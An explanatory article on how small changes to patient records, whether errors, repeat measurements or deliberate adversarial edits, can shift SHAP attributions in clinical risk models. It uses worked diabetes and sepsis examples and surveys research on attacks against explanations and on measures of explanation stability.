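# How small input changes shift SHAP explanations in clinical prediction models, and how this can mislead clinicians

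## What SHAP computes and how clinicians see it

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's prediction for one case among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed it for models of any kind in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and medical researchers now use it to show why a model rates a particular patient as high or low risk. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average patient's risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. SHAP adds 2 percentage points for that patient's age and 4 for blood pressure, and subtracts 1 for current medication. Each of these amounts is called a SHAP value, or attribution.

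Because the shares look like reasons, a clinician may treat them that way, for example by rechecking the first item on the list or dismissing an alert because that item seems trivial. But small changes to a patient's record, such as those from a repeat blood test or a typing error, can alter the shares and their order, sometimes while the risk estimate hardly changes.

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now or will develop it later. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SCORE2, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking status, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. The input is a row in a table, with one column per feature. Newer models take more features and combine them in ways that a list of weights can't show. At University Hospital Southampton,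 Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, trained such a model on 29,084 hospital stays to predict, at admission, how much care a patient would need after discharge. They attached SHAP values, which list each feature's contribution to a prediction, so that staff could see which data to review before making the final decision, which a risk of 53% alone would not show.

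### The Shapley formula

The arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. For a model with a set *F* of features, the SHAP value of feature *i* for one patient is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

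Here *S* is any subset of the features without *i*, including the empty subset. The term *v(S)* is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the patient's values and the rest are treated as unknown. The square bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the subset. That change usually depends on which features are already in the subset and their values. For example, a high lactate reading may add a lot to a sepsis score when blood pressure is unknown, but much less when blood pressure is known to be dangerously low.

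The fraction in front is the weight on each of these changes. If the patient's features are revealed to the model one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A SHAP value is therefore the feature's average change over all the orders. Three features have six orders, so a feature's change gets a weight of 1/3 when it is revealed first, 1/6 when it is revealed second, after one particular other feature (there are two such cases), and 1/3 when it is revealed last.

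Along any single order, the changes add up to the full prediction minus the output with nothing known, so the averages do too. A patient's SHAP values therefore sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of giving each feature a single additive share combines local accuracy with two further properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that feature's share does not fall.

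The proof gives SHAP a stronger theoretical basis than most rival methods, and Padmanabhan and colleagues say many people consider it the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. But none of the three properties compares two patients on the same model, so none guarantees that nearly identical records will get nearly identical SHAP values. The consistency property compares SHAP values for the same patient across two models.

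### Background data and removal

Most models cannot run with missing values, so to compute *v(S)*, the software fills in the unknown features with values from background data, a set of reference patients. These are often a random sample of the patients in the model's training data. When *S* is empty, every feature value comes from the background data, and *v(S)* is the average prediction for the reference patients, called the base value. A SHAP value is therefore always relative to those patients. A systolic pressure that is unusual compared with healthy outpatients may have a SHAP value near zero when the background data come from intensive-care patients.

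There are two main ways to do the filling in. Marginal removal draws the missing values from the background data regardless of the patient's other values. Conditional removal draws them from patients who resemble this one on the values already known. (Much of the literature calls the first "interventional" and the second "observational". The intervention is on the model's input and has nothing to do with treatment.)

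Both marginal and conditional removal have drawbacks. If a patient has a systolic pressure of 77 and the software treats the diastolic pressure as unknown, marginal removal may insert a diastolic pressure of 90 from someone else and run the model on a combination no living patient could have. Conditional removal avoids such records, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using survey data on 25,535 Americans. They built a linear model of five-year mortality from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Marginal removal gave BMI exactly zero credit, but conditional removal gave it some, because knowing someone's BMI changes what one expects of the features the model does use.

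Specialists disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional removal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes both positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal removal for almost all purposes because conditional removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal removal tests the model on inputs that never occur in real data. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question, and they ran an experiment supporting each method. With a loan-default model, resetting an applicant's features to the average in order of their marginal SHAP values cut the predicted odds of default much faster than resetting them in order of their conditional values. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of those 40 than the marginal ranking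 did.

A clinician who asks why a model flagged a particular patient is asking about the model, which favours marginal removal. However, part of every SHAP value then reflects how the model behaves on patients who could not exist. Two programs may also both report "SHAP values" but compute different things, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages and then offered marginal removal as an approximation that assumes the features are independent.

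### A worked example

An example is a logistic regression that predicts diabetes from glucose, BMI and age. Each input is standardised, so that 0 is the background mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model predicts log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the disease. Log-odds of 0 mean a risk of 50%, and negative values mean a lower risk. The base log-odds are −1.5, a risk of about 18%, and the weights are 0.8 for glucose, 0.8 for BMI and 0.5 for age.

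On this scale the Shapley formula becomes very simple. Each feature adds the same amount whenever it joins, so averaging over the orders changes nothing, and under marginal removal the SHAP value is the weight times the distance between the patient's value and the background mean. For a patient with glucose at 1.0, BMI at 0.9 and age at 0.2, the results are these:

| Feature | Patient's value | Weight | SHAP value (log-odds) | SHAP value (percentage points of risk) |
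|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 17.2 |
| BMI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 15.4 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.1 |

The log-odds values sum to 1.62. Adding the base of −1.5 gives 0.12, a risk of about 53%. Glucose is the top feature, the one with the largest SHAP value, but its value is only 0.08 higher than BMI's.

The last column divides the same prediction on the probability scale, where the order of joining does matter. If glucose joins first, it raises the risk from 18% to 33%, about 15 points. If it joins last, it raises the risk from 34% to 53%, about 19 points, because the logistic curve is steeper near 50%. The weighted average is 17.2 points. (To keep the sums short, the column uses the background mean for each unknown feature instead of averaging over individual background patients.) Both columns are correct but use different units. Log-odds are the usual convention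 for yes-or-no outcomes, as in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues plot probabilities. A reader who mistakes 0.80 in log-odds for 80 percentage points will be badly wrong, and several clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* at first found the axis labels and units unclear.

The choice of removal method also changes the SHAP values in this example, even though the patient, the model and the predicted risk stay the same. Suppose that glucose and BMI have a correlation of 0.5 in the background data, that age is independent of both, and that all three follow a normal distribution. Conditional removal would then give glucose a value of 0.82 and BMI a value of 0.70, because knowing either reading changes the best estimate of the other.

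### Estimating the values

Three features have eight subsets, and the number doubles with each feature added, so a model with 22 inputs has more than four million. Software therefore needs shortcuts. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 of them and classifies each by two separate decisions: how it removes features and how it makes the calculation tractable.

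KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, works with any model. It samples subsets of the features, and for each subset it fills in the remaining features from the background data and records the model's average output. It then fits a linear regression that predicts these outputs from which features were present, with weights chosen so that its coefficients estimate the SHAP values. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. The estimates depend on which subsets were sampled, so two runs on the same record can differ slightly.

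TreeSHAP removes this noise for models made of decision trees. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) made use of a tree's limited number of branches. Their algorithm tracks how the subsets of known features spread through those branches, so it can compute the exact average without listing the subsets one by one. They estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to reach low-noise values for a kidney-disease dataset with 10,745 visits and 333 features. The Southampton team used the TreeSHAP software, which offers more than one way of removing features. The values it gives are exact only for the way chosen.

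### What the clinician sees

The simplest display is a ranked list that groups features by whether they raise or lower the predicted risk. A waterfall plot, which gives more information, starts at the base value and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches the prediction, with different colours for increases and decreases. For the diabetes patient, glucose would move the total from −1.5 to −0.70, BMI would move it to 0.02, and age would move it to 0.12.

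Padmanabhan and colleagues draw such a plot for a patient in a public heart-disease dataset, using a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). The type of chest pain lowers the predicted probability by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram raises it by 0.14. With the smaller bars included, the prediction is 0.19 below the average. The two longest bars point in opposite directions, and chest pain type ranks first by only 0.01.

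Many electronic record systems can already show a risk score with its explanation on an emergency department's status board, according to *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, does something similar. It estimates whether a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. The US medical device regulator authorised it on 2 April 2024 (FDA, 2024).

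The agency's technical summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics reproduces, describes a random forest of 1,000 trees that takes up to 22 inputs from the patient's record and returns a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. The base value is the mean score in the training data, and adding the SHAP values to it gives the patient's score. The sample screen shows a patient with a score of 92, in the "very high" category. The heading for parameters that increase the risk lists a respiratory rate of 63 breaths per minute, then a systolic pressure of 77 and a raised level of procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection. A second group, for parameters that decrease the risk, lists the platelet count, creatinine, age and white cell count. Each line gives the measurement and when staff collected it.

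Although the model is a forest of trees, the software estimates its SHAP values by random sampling, in 100 rounds with a fixed random seed, instead of calculating them exactly. Clinicians at the bedside can easily miss this, and also that the score is not a probability. According to the FDA summary, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, so the SHAP values cannot be read as percentage points of risk. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tried the interface on 30 clinicians and specify in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* that it uses interventional values, meaning marginal removal.

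### What a SHAP value does not say

A positive SHAP value for respiratory rate means the patient's respiratory rate raised the model's output relative to the background patients. It does not mean that fast breathing caused the sepsis, or that slowing the breathing would cure it. The models learn from associations in past records, and SHAP values show how a model used those associations. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) warn in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* that a large SHAP value may result from confounding or an artefact in the data, and that establishing a cause requires separate methods.

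A simulation by Carriero and colleagues shows how far apart the two readings can be. They generated artificial patients so that they would know every cause in advance. In the simulation, smoking leads to high blood pressure, which leads to kidney disease. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin as inputs but leaving out diabetes. The model predicted well. On 100,000 new patients, it scored 0.80 on a standard measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and its risk estimates matched the observed rates.

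The SHAP values were wrong about three of the four inputs if read as causes. Insulin ranked as the most important feature, though it had no effect on the kidneys, because it was a proxy for the missing diagnosis of diabetes. Smoking ranked last because it added little to the model's predictions once blood pressure was included. Older age appeared to lower the risk because the data covered only people already in hospital, where the older patients had often come in for something else. The calculation was correct, and the values fairly described the model, which fairly described the data. But a doctor who stopped the insulin because it ranked first would have harmed the patient.

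The same caution applies to the diabetes example. Setting the patient's BMI to the background mean would cut the model's estimate from 53% to about 35%, but that drop only describes the equation. It would take trials or careful causal analysis to tell whether losing the weight would lower this person's risk by a similar amount, and the SHAP value of 0.72 is no evidence either way.

A SHAP value does not show whether the patient's record is correct. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the model used the input it was given. If a nurse typed the wrong glucose reading, SHAP could still faithfully divide the resulting prediction among the inputs, but the clinician would see an explanation based on a glucose level the patient did not have.

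## Attacks on the prediction and attacks on the explanation

A mistyped glucose reading usually changes both the predicted risk and the SHAP values. Someone who chooses the change deliberately can alter one and leave the other almost unchanged. Security researchers call such a deliberate change an attack, but their definitions compare only the record before and after the change, so they also cover a typing error or a second blood sample that happens to have the same effect.

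### Two definitions

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and put the attacks into one notation. Let *x* be the patient's record, *f* the model and *g(f, x)* the explanation of its output for that record, here the list of SHAP values. A prediction-level attack replaces *x* with a slightly different record *x′* that changes the output:

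$$x \to x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq f(x')$$

An explanation-level attack changes the explanation and keeps the output close to what it was:

$$x \to x' \;\Rightarrow\; \begin{cases} g(f,x) \neq g(f,x') \\ f(x) \approx f(x') \end{cases}$$

The symbols don't specify how close the two predictions must be. Many researchers require only that the predicted class stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues, whom Baniecki and Biecek credit with the first attack on an explanation, applied this rule to images. They altered an image in small steps, each in the direction that changed its explanation, while limiting the change to any one pixel and keeping the class the same. Requiring only the same class is too loose for a risk estimate. If a hospital raises an alert at 20%, predicted risks of 21% and 90% fall in the same class, but clinicians would not treat the two patients alike.

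Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation with the class held fixed. A version suited to clinical risk puts the limit on the output itself:

$$\max_{x' \in P(x)} D\bigl(g(f,x),\, g(f,x')\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \tau$$

*P(x)* is the set of plausible perturbations of the record, *D* measures how far apart two explanations are, and *τ* is the largest change in output that still counts as "nearly the same". Whoever runs the test has to choose all three, and a result means little without those choices.

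Most of the early experiments used data very different from tabular patient records. Baniecki and Biecek list nine works that attack explanations by changing the input alone. Seven used images, one used text, and one, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, used tabular security datasets.

### What the fixed sum allows

SHAP limits the attacker in a way that many other explanation methods do not. By local accuracy, a patient's SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data. If the background data stay the same, subtracting this equation for *x* from the one for *x′* gives

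$$\sum_i \bigl[\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)\bigr] = f(x') - f(x)$$

If an attack changes the SHAP explanation but not the prediction, the changes in the SHAP values must sum to zero, so the attack can only redistribute credit among the features.

In the diabetes example, the SHAP values were 0.80 for glucose and 0.72 for BMI. If the glucose reading falls from 1.0 to 0.94 and the BMI rises from 0.9 to 0.96, the SHAP values become 0.752 and 0.768. Age still contributes 0.10, so the sum stays at 1.62 and the predicted risk at 53%, but BMI is now the top feature.

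An attack can redistribute SHAP values by large amounts without changing their sum, because the values can be negative. For example, 2.00, −0.48 and 0.10 also add up to 1.62. Checking that the bars in a waterfall plot add up to the score therefore won't reveal the attack. Even KernelSHAP's sampled estimates will still add up, because the regression imposes the sum as a hard constraint, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains.

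When SHAP values are in log-odds, their sum can still change even if the predicted risk is held within a small tolerance. A rise in risk from 53% to 54% adds only 0.04 to the sum, while a rise from 2% to 3% adds 0.42, about half of what glucose contributed for the diabetes patient. A tolerance of one percentage point therefore limits the sum tightly for patients near 50% risk but loosely for patients at low risk, who are the majority in most screening programmes.

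### Four combinations

A small input change may alter the prediction, the explanation, both or neither. The table shows one case of each for the diabetes patient, whose original SHAP values were 0.80, 0.72 and 0.10.

| Prediction | Explanation | New values in the record | SHAP values (glucose, BMI, age) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same order | Glucose 0.98 | 0.78, 0.72, 0.10 | 53% |
| Same | New top feature | Glucose 0.94, BMI 0.96 | 0.75, 0.77, 0.10 | 53% |
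| Changed | New top feature | Glucose −1.0 | −0.80, 0.72, 0.10 | 19% |
| Changed | Same order | Glucose 0.50, BMI 0.45 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.10 | 35% |

The change in the top row could come from an ordinary repeat blood test and go unnoticed. In the second row, a new blood sample and a different set of scales leave the predicted risk unchanged, but the explanation now ranks weight above blood sugar. The consultation may then start with diet instead of another glucose test. A glucose value of −1.0 could appear if the laboratory filed another patient's result by mistake. The clinician then sees a low-risk patient whose blood sugar appears to be protective.

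For the bottom row, suppose the clinic calls back everyone above 40%, and someone who wants fewer call-backs understates both readings. The patient drops off the list, but a colleague who opens the record finds the same reasons in the same order as before. By local accuracy, the sum of the SHAP values must fall with the prediction, so a reader could notice the change by comparing the numbers, but not from a ranked list that omits them.

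Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, sort attacks differently, by whether a human expert would judge the output and the explanation to be right. In their medical example, a correct output with a wrong explanation may lead to the wrong treatment. When both are wrong but fit each other, the explanation can make people more confident in the wrong output. They also describe an attack in which a doctor misreads a scan that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker alters the scan so that the model's output matches the doctor's reading. They argue that an expert would spot most wrong outputs and explanations, which leaves the attacker with ambiguous cases where more than one reading is reasonable. Their framework is conceptual, and they did not test it experimentally.

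### A changed prediction with a preserved explanation

The combination in the bottom row of the table is particularly dangerous when staff use explanations to check the model, because a reviewer may assume that the decision is probably sound if the highlighted evidence looks the same as usual. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) noted that attacks which change the label but not the explanation matter when people use the explanation to validate the decision.

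Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, tested that reasoning on signals such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). Their attack pushes the classifier to a chosen wrong class while keeping the explanation on a chosen stretch of the signal. In one example, the classifier labels a normal heartbeat "abnormal" while the explanation concentrates on the region the attacker picked.

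An ordinary attack on the prediction makes a tiny change at almost every time point. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, this spreads importance outside the target region by an amount that grows with the length of the signal. The resulting scattered highlighting may reveal the attack. Their own method finds the short, connected stretches that matter most for both targets, then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within them. It limits the change at each point to 10% of the signal's range.

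Each explanation received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its highlighted points matched the reference region. On a synthetic dataset, with the explanation method TimeX++, an ordinary attack produced the attacker's chosen class in 85% of cases, but its explanations scored only 0.26. The dual-target attack produced the chosen class equally often, and its explanations scored 0.85. The researchers conclude that a stable explanation is a misleading sign of a robust decision.

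The medical results are less dramatic. On ECGs, the new attack succeeded in 95% of cases and scored 0.71, but the ordinary attack scored 0.64, about the same as random noise that rarely changed the class. On an epilepsy dataset, the explanations matched the originals very closely, up to 0.98, but only about a fifth of the attacks reached the chosen class. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method. They did not attack SHAP, and their technique needs a differentiable explanation method, which excludes those that work by sampling. The study shows that a preserved explanation does not prove that the decision is sound. It does not show how often an attacker could do the same with SHAP on a patient record, though the diabetes table shows that the arithmetic allows it.

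### A faithful explanation of a false record

When a small change to the input produces a very different explanation, the explanation method may not be at fault. Sinha and colleagues replaced fewer than 10% of the words in short texts. The model's predictions stayed the same, but the rank correlation between the old and new attributions fell by more than 20%. They concluded that the two explanation methods they tested were fragile.

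*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation can change while the label stays the same and still be faithful. Changing the words in an input may change how the model reaches its answer, and a faithful explanation should then change too. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning stayed the same, because a two-class model that chose at random would still give the same label half the time.

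To test the objection, Ju and colleagues built a two-part model that let them see which words it used without relying on an attribution method. The first part selects 20% of the words in a film review, and the second part classifies the review from those words alone. They then searched for the synonym swaps that changed the selection most while leaving the predicted label the same. With 10% of the words swapped, 31.8% of the reviews had a version in which the model used none of the words it had used before, counting synonyms as the same word. With 20% swapped, the share rose to 50.5%. For these reviews, an attribution method that gave the same explanation for both versions would have been wrong.

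These percentages are worst cases from a deliberate search on a language model, so they don't apply to patient records. The same reasoning does apply to the diabetes model. If the laboratory files a glucose of −1.0 for a patient whose true value is 1.0, the SHAP value of −0.80 correctly describes what the model did with −1.0, but the false record misleads the clinician about the patient.

The same explanation would be wrong by Vadillo and colleagues' standard, because it differs from the one an expert who knew the patient would give. Ju and colleagues hold that an explanation method should be judged by how faithful it is to the model, even if people find the result unconvincing. Both standards are useful, but they call for different remedies, since a better explanation method cannot correct a false glucose reading. Researchers who report "wrong explanations" therefore have to say which standard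 they applied.

### Where the fault lies

A shift in SHAP values may come from the data, the model or SHAP itself, and it is not always an error. For example, if a patient's lactate has doubled since the morning, the explanation should change.

When a record contains a false entry, the error is in the data, and correcting the entry and rerunning the model restores both the prediction and the explanation.

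The model is at fault when two records describe the same patient equally well but it treats them very differently for no medical reason. For example, results from two blood samples taken minutes apart might fall on opposite sides of a threshold the model learned from noise. The SHAP explanation then accurately reflects a real defect in the model. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani and colleagues similarly attributed the fragile explanations in their own attack to the vulnerability of the underlying neural network.

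The error comes from SHAP when its values misstate how the model used the record. The clearest case is sampling error. If two runs on the same record with different random seeds give different top features, the difference comes from SHAP's sampling, because the patient's record and the model haven't changed.

It is harder to decide whether SHAP is at fault when marginal removal creates impossible patients. Two models that agree on every realistic patient may then have different SHAP values, and a small change in the record can bring different impossible combinations of values into the average. The calculation is still correct by its own definition. Such differences may be useful to a developer looking for odd behaviour in a model, but a clinician asking about a particular patient has good reason to call them a fault of SHAP.

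Standard faithfulness tests are of limited help in distinguishing these cases. A common test removes the highest-ranked features and measures how far the prediction falls. Ju and colleagues used tests of this kind to compare three attribution methods for text, and found that any of the three could score best depending on how they removed the words. These tests also compare the explanation only with the model, so a faithful explanation of a false record passes. Detecting the false record requires outside evidence, such as a repeat sample or the original laboratory report.

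### Measuring the shift

Researchers use several measures of how much an explanation has changed, and these can give conflicting results. The table shows invented SHAP values for a sepsis patient before and after two changes to the record. The prediction stays the same, so each column has the same sum.

| | Original | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
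| Respiratory rate | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Creatinine | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Top feature | Lactate | Respiratory rate | Lactate |
| Top-3 overlap (Jaccard) | | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Distance (Euclidean) | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The simplest measure is whether the top feature has changed. Top-*k* overlap compares the sets of the *k* highest-ranked features. The Jaccard version divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. After change A, lactate and respiratory rate are still in the top three, but creatinine has replaced systolic pressure. Two of the four features are therefore in both sets, and the overlap is 0.50. Some researchers divide by *k* instead, which gives 0.67.

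Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. If *d* is the number of places each feature moves and *n* is the number of features, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. After change A, four features move by one place each, which gives 0.80. With more features, the measure becomes less sensitive to changes at the top of the list. In a model with 22 inputs, swapping only the first two leaves a correlation of 0.999, even though the clinician sees a different first reason on the screen. Rankings can use signed or absolute values, and the choice matters when some features lower the risk.

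Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the SHAP values. By this measure, change B moves the values about nine times as far as change A, but it doesn't change their order. Chen, Guo and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with tabular data. The explanation closer to the original keeps only two of its top three features, while the more distant one keeps all three. They argue that people look at the first few features, so an attack or defence based on distance targets the wrong property. That is a fair argument for a ranked list, but on a waterfall plot, which shows the lengths of the bars, a lactate bar that has nearly doubled could also mislead a clinician.

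Max-sensitivity, a common worst-case measure, is also based on distance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it as the largest distance between a record's explanation and that of any other record within a given radius. A low max-sensitivity does not guarantee a good explanation, because a method that gave every patient the same explanation would score zero.

### Why a rank can flip when the values barely move

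The order of two features depends only on which has the larger SHAP value. If each value can move by up to *δ*, the order is certain to hold only if the gap between the two values is larger than 2*δ*. The diabetes patient's SHAP values for glucose and BMI differed by 0.08, so shifting each by just over 0.04 in opposite directions was enough to reverse their order. In that model, changing each reading by about 0.05 standard deviations produces this shift. A patient with SHAP values of 1.20 and 0.32 has the same sum and the same predicted risk, but reversing the order would take a shift eleven times as large.

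Chen, Guo and colleagues use the gap to define a measure they call thickness. They follow a straight line from the original record to a changed one, calculate the share of the line on which the first feature stays ahead, and average that share over many changed records. On the line from the original diabetes record to the one with glucose at 0.94 and BMI at 0.96, glucose stays ahead for 83% of the length. Chen, Guo and colleagues developed the measure for explanations based on a neural network's gradients, but the reasoning about gaps applies to any ranked list.

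Narrow gaps between attributions also make a ranking vulnerable to noise in the calculation. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation method 50 times on the same record and measured how much the features' attributions overlapped across runs. Their score is 0 when two features' attributions are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. If the estimates follow normal distributions with the same spread, a gap of 0.08 scores 0.98 when the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, but 0.55 when it is 0.08. They call an explanation *k*-stable if every pair among its top *k* features scores above a chosen threshold.

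SHAP values were practically identical from run to run on a diabetes dataset, so neighbouring features scored 1 even when their values were close. The values overlapped more on heart-disease data, mainly among the less important features. However, Conti and colleagues never altered a record, and agreement between runs shows only that the calculation has converged.

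## Why attributions can change while the prediction stays the same

A prediction is the model's output for one record, but the SHAP values that explain it also depend on the model's outputs for many hybrid records, which combine some of the patient's values with values from the background data. In a model with three features, six of the eight average outputs *v(S)* come from hybrid records, and the other two are the base value and the prediction. Those six can change while the other two stay the same, which may shift credit from one feature to another.

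### Offsetting changes in a linear model

In the diabetes model, a fall in glucose and an equal rise in BMI cancel out because both features have the same weight. Suppose a second set of measurements exactly swaps the patient's two readings:

| Feature | First value | First SHAP value | Second value | Second SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| BMI | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
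| Age | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The risk is still 53%, but BMI is now the top feature.

If one standard deviation is 30 mg/dL for glucose and 7 points for BMI, the readings have changed by 3 mg/dL and 0.7 points. ISO 15197, the international standard for home glucose meters, requires 95% of readings to fall within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% at higher levels. A meter can therefore be off by 15 mg/dL, five times the change here, and still meet the standard. Hospital analysers are more precise, but a patient's blood glucose can easily change by 3 mg/dL between two samples on the same morning. For someone 1.70 m tall, 0.7 BMI points is about 2 kg, which heavier clothes and a meal could explain.

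Each SHAP value moved by only 0.08, but the first reason on a ranked list changed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports the same mismatch between distance and ranking when the record stays fixed and researchers rerun SHAP or retrain the model. Euclidean distance can understate the instability, while rank-based measures reveal changes even in the top feature.

The order of the SHAP values can also change when the input changes don't cancel exactly. If glucose alone falls by 0.11 standard deviations, or 3.3 mg/dL, its SHAP value drops to 0.71, just below BMI's 0.72. The predicted risk falls from 53% to 51%, and few clinicians would treat patients with those two risks differently.

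When two features have different weights, the one with the smaller weight must change proportionally more to offset a change in the other. A rise of 0.16 in a feature with a weight of 0.5 would offset a fall of 0.1 in glucose. More features allow more combinations of offsetting changes, because in a linear model with *d* features one can choose *d* − 1 of the changes freely and use the last one to cancel them. Both the model and SHAP are working correctly here. The two records have the same predicted risk, and the SHAP values show that glucose contributed slightly less to the second prediction and BMI slightly more.

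### Thresholds in decision trees

In decision trees, equally small input changes can shift much more credit between features. For example, an invented sepsis rule outputs 1 if lactate is above 2.0 mmol/L or creatinine is above 1.5 mg/dL, and 0 otherwise. The background data consist of one reference patient below both cut-offs.

A patient has a lactate of 2.1 and a creatinine of 1.5. If lactate joins first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and creatinine then adds nothing. If creatinine joins first, the output stays at 0 until lactate raises it. Lactate gets all the credit in both orders. A repeat sample with a lactate of 2.0 and a creatinine of 1.6 reverses the result:

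| Lactate | Creatinine | Output | SHAP value of lactate | SHAP value of creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that one value crossing its cut-off is enough to change the explanation. When both values are above their cut-offs, whichever feature is added first gets the credit. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature receives half.

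A smaller change in the measurement would shift the SHAP values just as much if it still crossed the cut-off. If the laboratory reported three decimals, for example, lactate readings of 1.999 and 2.001 would fall on different sides. In the linear model, by contrast, halving the change in a reading halves the change in its SHAP value.

The general form of this mechanism follows from a formula in Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. A tree sends each record down its branches to an end point, called a leaf, and outputs the value stored there. The SHAP value of feature *i* is then a weighted sum of the leaf values:

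$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} a_{i,\ell}\, w_\ell$$

Here *w*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the value stored at leaf ℓ. The coefficient *a*<sub>i,ℓ</sub> is the average change in the probability that a hybrid record reaches that leaf when feature *i* takes the patient's value instead of a background value. The patient's record reaches only one leaf, which sets the prediction, but the hybrids may reach many others. If a reading crosses a threshold, hybrids can end at different leaves even when the patient's record still ends at a leaf with the same value.

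If no reading crosses any of the tree's thresholds, every hybrid follows the same path as before and the SHAP values do not change. Most small changes therefore have no effect on a tree's explanation, but a few make it change abruptly.

Averaging makes the jumps smaller in a random forest. In a forest of 1,000 trees, each with an output between 0 and 1, crossing a threshold in a single tree can change a SHAP value by at most 0.002. But the trees are trained on overlapping samples of the same patients, so many of them may split lactate at nearly the same level, and a small change in lactate can then affect hundreds of trees at once. Boosted trees, another common type of model, add the trees' outputs instead of averaging them, so they lack this protection.

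Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a forest of 200 trees to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without changing the forest, Patel then replaced each exact age with a single representative age for its band, which moved ages by 6.4 years on average when there were three bands. Patel used KernelSHAP to explain the predictions for the same 120 people before and after the replacement. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of them had a large change in attribution while their predicted class stayed the same.

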